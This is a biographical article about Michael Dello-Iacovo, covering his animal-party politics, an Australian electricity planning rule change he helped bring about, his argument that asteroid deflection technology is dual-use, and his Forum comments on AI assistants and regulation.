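Dello-Iacovo joined the Animal Justice Party because he felt the animal movement had neglected working inside political parties. He suspected that early advice on high-impact careers from groups such as 80,000 Hours had focused on Britain and the United States, where small parties have less chance of influence.

He also thought a dedicated member of a small party could become senior quickly and gain modest influence over its policy. He himself helped run the New South Wales branch and, according to Sentientism, sat on the party's national policy committee and the committee of its youth wing.

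Dello-Iacovo thinks a small party can matter even if it wins no seats. He made this point to someone who had written that the voting system would probably never let France's animalist party elect a deputy. He accepted that larger parties negotiate more readily when they fear losing a seat. But he argued that votes for the small party also show them how many people care about animals, and that they may adopt some of its policies to win those voters.

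Where elections are close, a larger party could plausibly change its policy to win over an animal party's voters. If a candidate loses by 500 votes and the animal party got 2,000, a promise on battery cages could be worth making. But the same promise might lose the candidate more than 500 votes among farmers. Dello-Iacovo gave no example of a larger party changing its policy for this reason.

### Changing the rules on electricity

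The best-documented policy change in his writing concerns electricity rather than animals. In *Lessons from 1.5 years in energy consumer advocacy*, he described a request he and colleagues wrote to change how Australia plans its local electricity networks. The old rules required companies to plan mainly for the hottest days, when demand peaks, although millions of homes now have solar panels that send power back into the grid. He proposed longer-term plans and public maps showing where the network has room for more solar.

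Anyone in Australia can lodge such a request, and the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) has to consider it and reply. Dello-Iacovo's team lodged theirs in January 2025 after about four months of work. When he wrote his post, he estimated an 80% chance of a rule similar to the AEMC's published options.

The forecast came true on July 16, 2026, when AEMC's *Enhancing Distribution Network Planning and Reporting* (2026) replaced the annual planning report with a longer-term plan. The commission made its own version of the requested rule, which it calls a "more preferable" rule. Network companies will have to look 20 years ahead. The AEMC left the details of data reporting to another regulator. Energy Consumers Australia (2026), Dello-Iacovo's former employer, said the decision endorsed several of its original recommendations.

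Dello-Iacovo estimated that the request would save consumers A$15–143 million by 2040, after the networks' costs of complying. He credited himself with about a quarter of this. The larger part of the estimate came from getting more value out of equipment such as home solar panels and batteries. At the low end, he calculated it as follows:

1. Such equipment could bring A$11 billion in benefits by 2040.
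2. Better planning rules might account for 1% of that, or A$110 million.
3. An 80% chance of success reduces this to A$88 million.
4. The request brought the reform forward by two years out of 15, so it gets credit for about 13%, or A$12 million.

Now that the rule exists, the 80% becomes 100%, which would raise his range to about A$19–179 million if the final version works as well as the one he modeled. The two-year figure is much less certain. He was fairly confident of at least one year because nobody else seemed about to start the process, but using one year would halve the estimate. He called the upper end "surprisingly and suspiciously" high for about six months of focused work.

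The post's one commenter pointed out that Dello-Iacovo had left out the cost of doing the work, and compared benefits of about $100 million with costs of roughly $100,000, a return of 1,000 to one. Dello-Iacovo thought A$200,000 was closer to the true cost. With his original range of benefits, that gives a return of between 75 and 715 to one. He had also noted in the post that a dollar saved by an Australian household does less good, on average, than a dollar for someone in a poor country.

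The success rate surprised the reader more. Of 548 requests people had initiated, a little over half led to rules in force, while the reader would have guessed about 10%. Dello-Iacovo suggested that organizations may lodge requests only when they expect to win, so the rate would fall if more outsiders followed his advice. A rule in force can also differ a lot from the original request, as later happened in his own case.

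Unlike an ordinary outsider, his employer also has regular access to ministers and regulators, and it is funded by a levy on energy consumers. He says many people in the industry already wanted this reform, but nobody had made it a priority.

Advocates for farmed animals face much stronger opponents. In another Forum comment, Dello-Iacovo wrote that changing energy policy in Australia had been "surprisingly easy" and changing farmed-animal policy "surprisingly hard". A network company can comply with a planning rule by hiring one or two more people, but a ban would put a slaughterhouse out of business.

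He wasn't sure whether wild-animal policy would be more like the first or the second. Few people have a financial interest in wild animals' suffering, he reasoned, so advocates might get some quick wins. But few people would campaign for wild animals either, and advocates would first need a measure they could expect to help the animals. Better screens on power-station intakes would be a modest request, but Dello-Iacovo's note on fish leaves open whether the fish saved by the screens would suffer less.

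## Asteroid deflection, AI and the risks of protective technology

People build a dual-use technology for its benefits but can also use it to cause harm. For example, a laboratory that makes a virus more contagious to prepare for a pandemic may also show an attacker how to start one. In *Why making asteroid deflection tech might be bad*, Dello-Iacovo applied this idea to his own field. A spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid on a collision course with Earth might also be able to push a harmless asteroid toward Earth.

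He posted the piece on May 20, 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Asteroids* page, where it had 27 points. The argument dates back to at least September 24, 2018, when the Lifeboat Foundation published *Asteroids and comets as space weapons*, a blog entry with the same opening paragraphs.

### The deflection dilemma

Dello-Iacovo took the argument from the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, who offered it in the 1990s as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations. In their argument, species that never learn to deflect asteroids eventually die in an impact, while those that do learn eventually steer an asteroid into their own planet, by accident or on purpose. Sagan and Ostro thought it was too early to develop the technology, given the record of world politics.

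In its essay *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, traces the worry back to the American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s.

Dello-Iacovo added that humanity has survived natural hazards for a very long time, while most of today's worst threats, such as nuclear weapons, come from recent technology. This is a reason to be suspicious of powerful inventions in general, but it is weak evidence about any particular one.

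Dello-Iacovo named states and terrorist groups as possible attackers but described only an attack by a state in detail. In his scenario, a government secretly discovers an asteroid about 20 meters across that will pass close to Earth, and sends a spacecraft to redirect it at an enemy. Astronomers often notice objects of this size only hours or days before they pass, so the victim might mistake the strike for a natural disaster and not retaliate. He acknowledged that open tracking programs make such a secret hard to keep, but wondered whether a government could order an agency like NASA to stay silent.

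Dello-Iacovo thought it unclear whether the benefits of asteroid deflection technology outweigh its risks, but he leaned towards the risks being greater, which he called "an unfortunate conclusion for a PhD candidate researching asteroid exploration and deflection". He wanted someone to do a proper cost-benefit analysis. He also warned that research into how to hit a city with an asteroid, and even his own post, could help an attacker.

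### How the two risks compare

The table shows how often asteroids of different sizes hit Earth. The figure for 140-meter asteroids comes from *Planetary Defence*, a chapter by Byers and Boley (2023), and the rest are Dello-Iacovo's. The chapter gives the same figure as he does for 1-kilometer asteroids.

| Minimum diameter | Average time between impacts | Average chance per century |
|---|---|---|
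| 10 meters | 10 years | about 10 impacts expected |
| 140 meters | 30,000 years | 1 in 300 |
| 1 kilometer | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5 kilometers | 20 million years | 1 in 200,000 |

*Risks from Asteroids*, a 2022 Forum post, puts the chance of an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometers across hitting Earth at about 1 in 6,000, apparently per century.

These are long-run averages, and astronomers have already tracked most of the large asteroids. If they have found 95% of those above 5 kilometers, and none of these is heading for Earth, the chance of an impact this century falls from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 4 million.

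Dello-Iacovo regarded only asteroids above about 5 kilometers as an existential threat. His attack scenario involves a much smaller asteroid that would threaten a city rather than the human species. He left out deliberate strikes with asteroids of 10 kilometers or more because asteroids that large are much harder to move, and astronomers think they have found all the ones near Earth.

The two risks can still be compared by expected deaths. Suppose a 5-kilometer asteroid would kill all 8 billion people. A 1 in 200,000 chance of impact per century would then mean 40,000 expected deaths. An attack that killed a million people would need a 4% chance of happening each century to match that. If tracking has reduced the natural risk to 1 in 4 million, a 0.2% chance would be enough.

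Longtermists would consider extinction far worse than the destruction of one city, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The exception would be if destroying the city led to something worse, such as a nuclear war. Dello-Iacovo cited a 2007 estimate by Jason Matheny that research on detecting and deflecting asteroids could save a year of life for $2.50, which depends on counting the lives of future generations.

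Dello-Iacovo wrote that a 20-meter asteroid would release about 30 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but an asteroid that size might not destroy a city. When a 19-meter asteroid exploded high above Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, the shockwave sent over a thousand people to the hospital but killed nobody. The asteroid that leveled more than 2,000 square kilometers of Siberian forest in 1908, an area larger than Greater London, was 50 to 70 meters across, according to Byers and Boley.

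### What readers answered

In the post, Dello-Iacovo set aside accidents from moving asteroids for mining or research. One reader thought this was a mistake, because a mining project could give an attacker cover. The reader added that the equipment for moving asteroids could probably also stop an attack. Someone replied that NASA had recently come close to moving a small asteroid before cancelling the mission.

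Another reader recommended Vision of Earth's *Asteroid Manipulation Poster* (2019), which lists reasons to bring asteroids closer to Earth. Asteroids contain metals, water and material for fuel, which are expensive to launch from the ground. The poster warns that weaponized asteroids may soon be easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, because the technology is legal and has peaceful uses.

A reader also pointed out that Dello-Iacovo had defined an existential threat too narrowly, as something that could kill all humans or all life. A broader definition doesn't affect the asteroid argument much, since destroying one city wouldn't permanently ruin humanity's prospects either. The same reader asked why discussions of the dilemma leave out the simpler danger that a country could use nuclear explosives built for deflection directly against targets on Earth.

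Dello-Iacovo had written that support for deflection was so entrenched that arguing for less spending might backfire. The reader had hardly heard of the technology outside effective altruism and doubted that the public had any firm opinion. Dello-Iacovo answered that he meant people in space science and engineering, based on his own experience, and that researchers and policymakers were the people who would need convincing. The reader agreed, but pointed out that a small group with little public attention might be easier to influence.

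Dello-Iacovo defended the argument again in the comments on Joel Tan's October 2022 *Shallow Report on Asteroids*. Tan had left misuse out of his estimates. He reasoned that no great power would use an asteroid big enough to destroy itself too, and that smaller ones would do no more than nuclear weapons and would also risk nuclear retaliation. Dello-Iacovo replied that an asteroid strike could look natural, that smaller groups might eventually get deflection technology, and that even a slight increase in risk could outweigh the benefits. He suggested improving detection instead.

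A critic replied that nobody could hide the launch of a deep-space probe, so other countries would work out what had happened. The critic added that a small error could send the asteroid into the attacker's own territory, and that a weapon disguised as an accident can't deter anyone. MichaelDello clarified that he was imagining one country detecting an asteroid of about 50 meters before anyone else did. He accepted the critic's other points.

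A larger asteroid makes the scenario more dangerous, but an attacker would have to find it and calculate its path many months before anyone else noticed it. A few days' lead wouldn't be enough, since NASA's DART spacecraft took ten months to reach the harmless asteroid, about 160 meters across, that it deliberately hit in September 2022.

On the day of the DART impact, two other Forum readers attempted a rough version of the calculation Dello-Iacovo had asked for. One made up probabilities for each step needed for someone to destroy the Earth with an asteroid in the next 50 years, and the other thought two of those probabilities were far too high.

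| Step | First reader | With the second reader's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to destroy the Earth | about 1 | about 1 |
| They are able to deflect asteroids | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| It is their easiest method | 1 in 7 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A suitable asteroid is close enough | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Nobody stops them before launch | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| They aim it successfully | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
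| Nobody deflects it again | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| All steps together | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 80 billion |

The first reader put the chance that deflection would save the world from a natural impact at 1 in 4 billion. On that reader's numbers, misuse is about 700 times as likely as a rescue. With the second reader's changes, a rescue is 20 times as likely as misuse. Both readers said they were relying on intuition, so the exercise mainly shows how much the answer depends on who could deflect an asteroid and whether they would have easier ways to kill people.

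### Why asteroids make poor weapons

In 2024, Founders Pledge published the most detailed reply to the dilemma. The essay responds to Sagan and doesn't mention Dello-Iacovo, but much of it applies to Dello-Iacovo's scenario.

Its central argument is that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss, which almost any push will do if it comes early enough, while an attacker has to steer it into one small region of space. Hitting a particular city is harder still. New York, for example, covers only about one part in 650,000 of the Earth's surface. A country could therefore become good at planetary defense without being able to attack anyone with an asteroid.

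Asteroids are also slow weapons. By the essay's calculation, even one moving at 240,000 miles per hour would take over 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. By then the political situation might have changed, and the defender might have pushed the asteroid away. Each asteroid also works only once. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would find biological weapons much cheaper.

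Dello-Iacovo's scenario avoids some of these objections. Founders Pledge assumes that both sides would know about any asteroid big enough for a destructive attack, while he imagined one that only the attacker had found. A surprise attack would leave no time for a second deflection. A state that wanted to avoid blame might also accept a slow weapon. But aiming the asteroid would still be a problem, and the need for secrecy would make it harder because the attacker couldn't openly test the system first.

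The essay quotes a RAND study that partly supports each side. Its researchers thought an attacker could routinely find a suitable asteroid within a month or two, with the force of anything from a small to a very large nuclear weapon. But they expected the attack itself to take months, and thought asteroids might be "of only academic interest" to countries that already had nuclear weapons.

Founders Pledge concedes that the danger could grow if people settle the solar system. Settlers might routinely move asteroids for mining, and those on Mars could attack Earth without damaging their own planet. An appendix to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, the Forum version of the essay, also considers hackers who take over a deflection mission. The hackers would face the same aiming problem, unless the asteroid was already on course to hit Earth.

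These arguments make a secret strike by a state unlikely in the near future. They are less reassuring about mining accidents or a distant future with many spacefaring groups. Dello-Iacovo favored better detection, which would help in either case if astronomers published what they found, since the attacker he describes needs an asteroid nobody else knows about.

### Dams, AI and regulation

Protection can also backfire when nobody intends any harm. On LessWrong, michael_dello was fascinated by a claim that dams make floods rarer but increase the average damage per year. He asked whether people should stop building dams, and whether fighting bushfires also increases damage by leaving more fuel for the next fire. One reader agreed about the fires, and another explained that dams encourage people to build on flood plains, and that the economic gains might exceed the extra damage. Asteroid deflection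 could likewise be worth having even if it creates a new danger.

In the asteroid post, Dello-Iacovo compared his position with that of AI safety researchers. He thought they had little hope of persuading people to develop less AI, so they worked on making it safer. Deflection seemed similar to him because cheaper launches and better engines would make it easier even if nobody worked on it directly.

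The comparison is weaker in other ways. A few space agencies do most deflection work, while many companies expect to make money from AI. Waiting also adds little risk when the danger is a very large asteroid. By Dello-Iacovo's figures, ten years without a defense would mean about a 1 in 2 million chance of a 5-kilometer asteroid hitting Earth. Delaying deflection may therefore be easier and have smaller downsides than delaying AI.

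People who don't want to delay deflection technology could still make it safer. Founders Pledge mentions agreements to share the exact path of any asteroid a country moves, and a rule that only international groups may move asteroids. *Research into the dual-use risks of asteroid safety* proposes looking for defensive techniques that would be little help to an attacker.

Dello-Iacovo later commented on AI directly, in a Forum discussion of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He agreed that language models at the time did not seem to threaten a global catastrophe, but he worried about what would happen once companies connected them to digital assistants that could do more than write text. He wrote that even an assistant that could only make bookings and send emails might become concerning "very fast". Developers have since given language models these abilities and many others.

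He then asked, as "a complete spitball", whether a small but spectacular failure might be useful. If an AI assistant caused some security breaches and a lot of lost productivity, developers might slow down. Someone replied that a failure was almost certain anyway, but that it would have to be worse than lost productivity to slow them down. They said social media had arguably already contributed to deaths by radicalizing people, and that hadn't slowed it down. Dello-Iacovo called this a "very fair response".

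Another problem with the idea is that people may learn the wrong lesson. A company that suffers an embarrassing breach might fix that one fault and carry on, and the public might conclude that AI failures are manageable. Dello-Iacovo did not suggest that anyone should cause a failure deliberately.

In a separate comment, michael_dello looked to environmental law as a guide to how quickly governments might regulate AI. Slow progress on climate change made him pessimistic. He found some hope in HFCs, a group of refrigerants, which he said governments had banned fairly quickly once they understood the problem.

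He was probably thinking of CFCs, the older refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. HFCs, which were among the replacements, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries did not agree to phase them down until 2016. The CFC example still shows that governments can act within about 13 years, though that is a long time compared with the pace of AI development.

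One reader answered that good arguments and technical solutions aren't enough to get a law passed. Fossil fuel companies had spent decades lobbying politicians and misleading the public, and voters dislike measures that raise the price of petrol or heating. The reader expected AI to be harder to regulate than the climate, partly because climate damage is already measurable.

### Is it selfish to avoid long shots?

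In about 2016, Dello-Iacovo asked Forum readers whether donors are selfish if they refuse to fund work on asteroids or AI because it may cost them a great deal and make no difference. He imagined a donor called Alex who will give away $1 million. Alex could save 250 people by giving to a poverty charity that can save a life for $4,000. Alex estimates that giving to an organization that works on existential risk would save 2,500 lives on average, but would most likely achieve nothing. If success meant saving 8 billion people, the chance of success would be about 1 in 3.2 million.

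Alex gives to the poverty charity. Dello-Iacovo suspected "some kind of moral narcissism" in choosing a better chance of personally making a difference over doing more good on average. He said he wasn't accusing everyone who gives to poverty charities. He counted himself as an Alex, since his own donations had gone overwhelmingly to such charities.

Several readers thought he had misdescribed the motive. One suggested that many donors who call themselves risk-averse don't trust the estimate of 2,500 lives, because people are bad at abstract reasoning about rare events. Those donors might be wrong about the odds, but that doesn't make them selfish. The charge of selfishness fits better if Alex accepts the estimate and still chooses the poverty charity because saving someone for certain feels better.

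Another reader compared existential-risk research to insurance for humanity, pointing out that cautious people buy insurance even though they lose money on average. A donor who is cautious about what happens to the world might therefore have more reason to fund this research than one who isn't. Alex, however, is cautious about the chance of wasting their own money.

A researcher who had moved from work on tropical diseases to existential risk admitted to a "nagging voice" about never knowing whether the work had mattered, and donated to global health charities to quiet it. The researcher thought the movement benefits from having some people who take long shots and others who prefer measurable results. But this justifies Alex's donations only if too few people are funding poverty charities. If existential-risk groups are shorter of money, Alex's next dollar should go to them.

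Other readers questioned whether preventing extinction would be good, given how much suffering the future might contain. Dello-Iacovo said that, for the purposes of the question, he had assumed it would be. More broadly, he thought the future could be good or bad, and he wasn't sure how likely each was.
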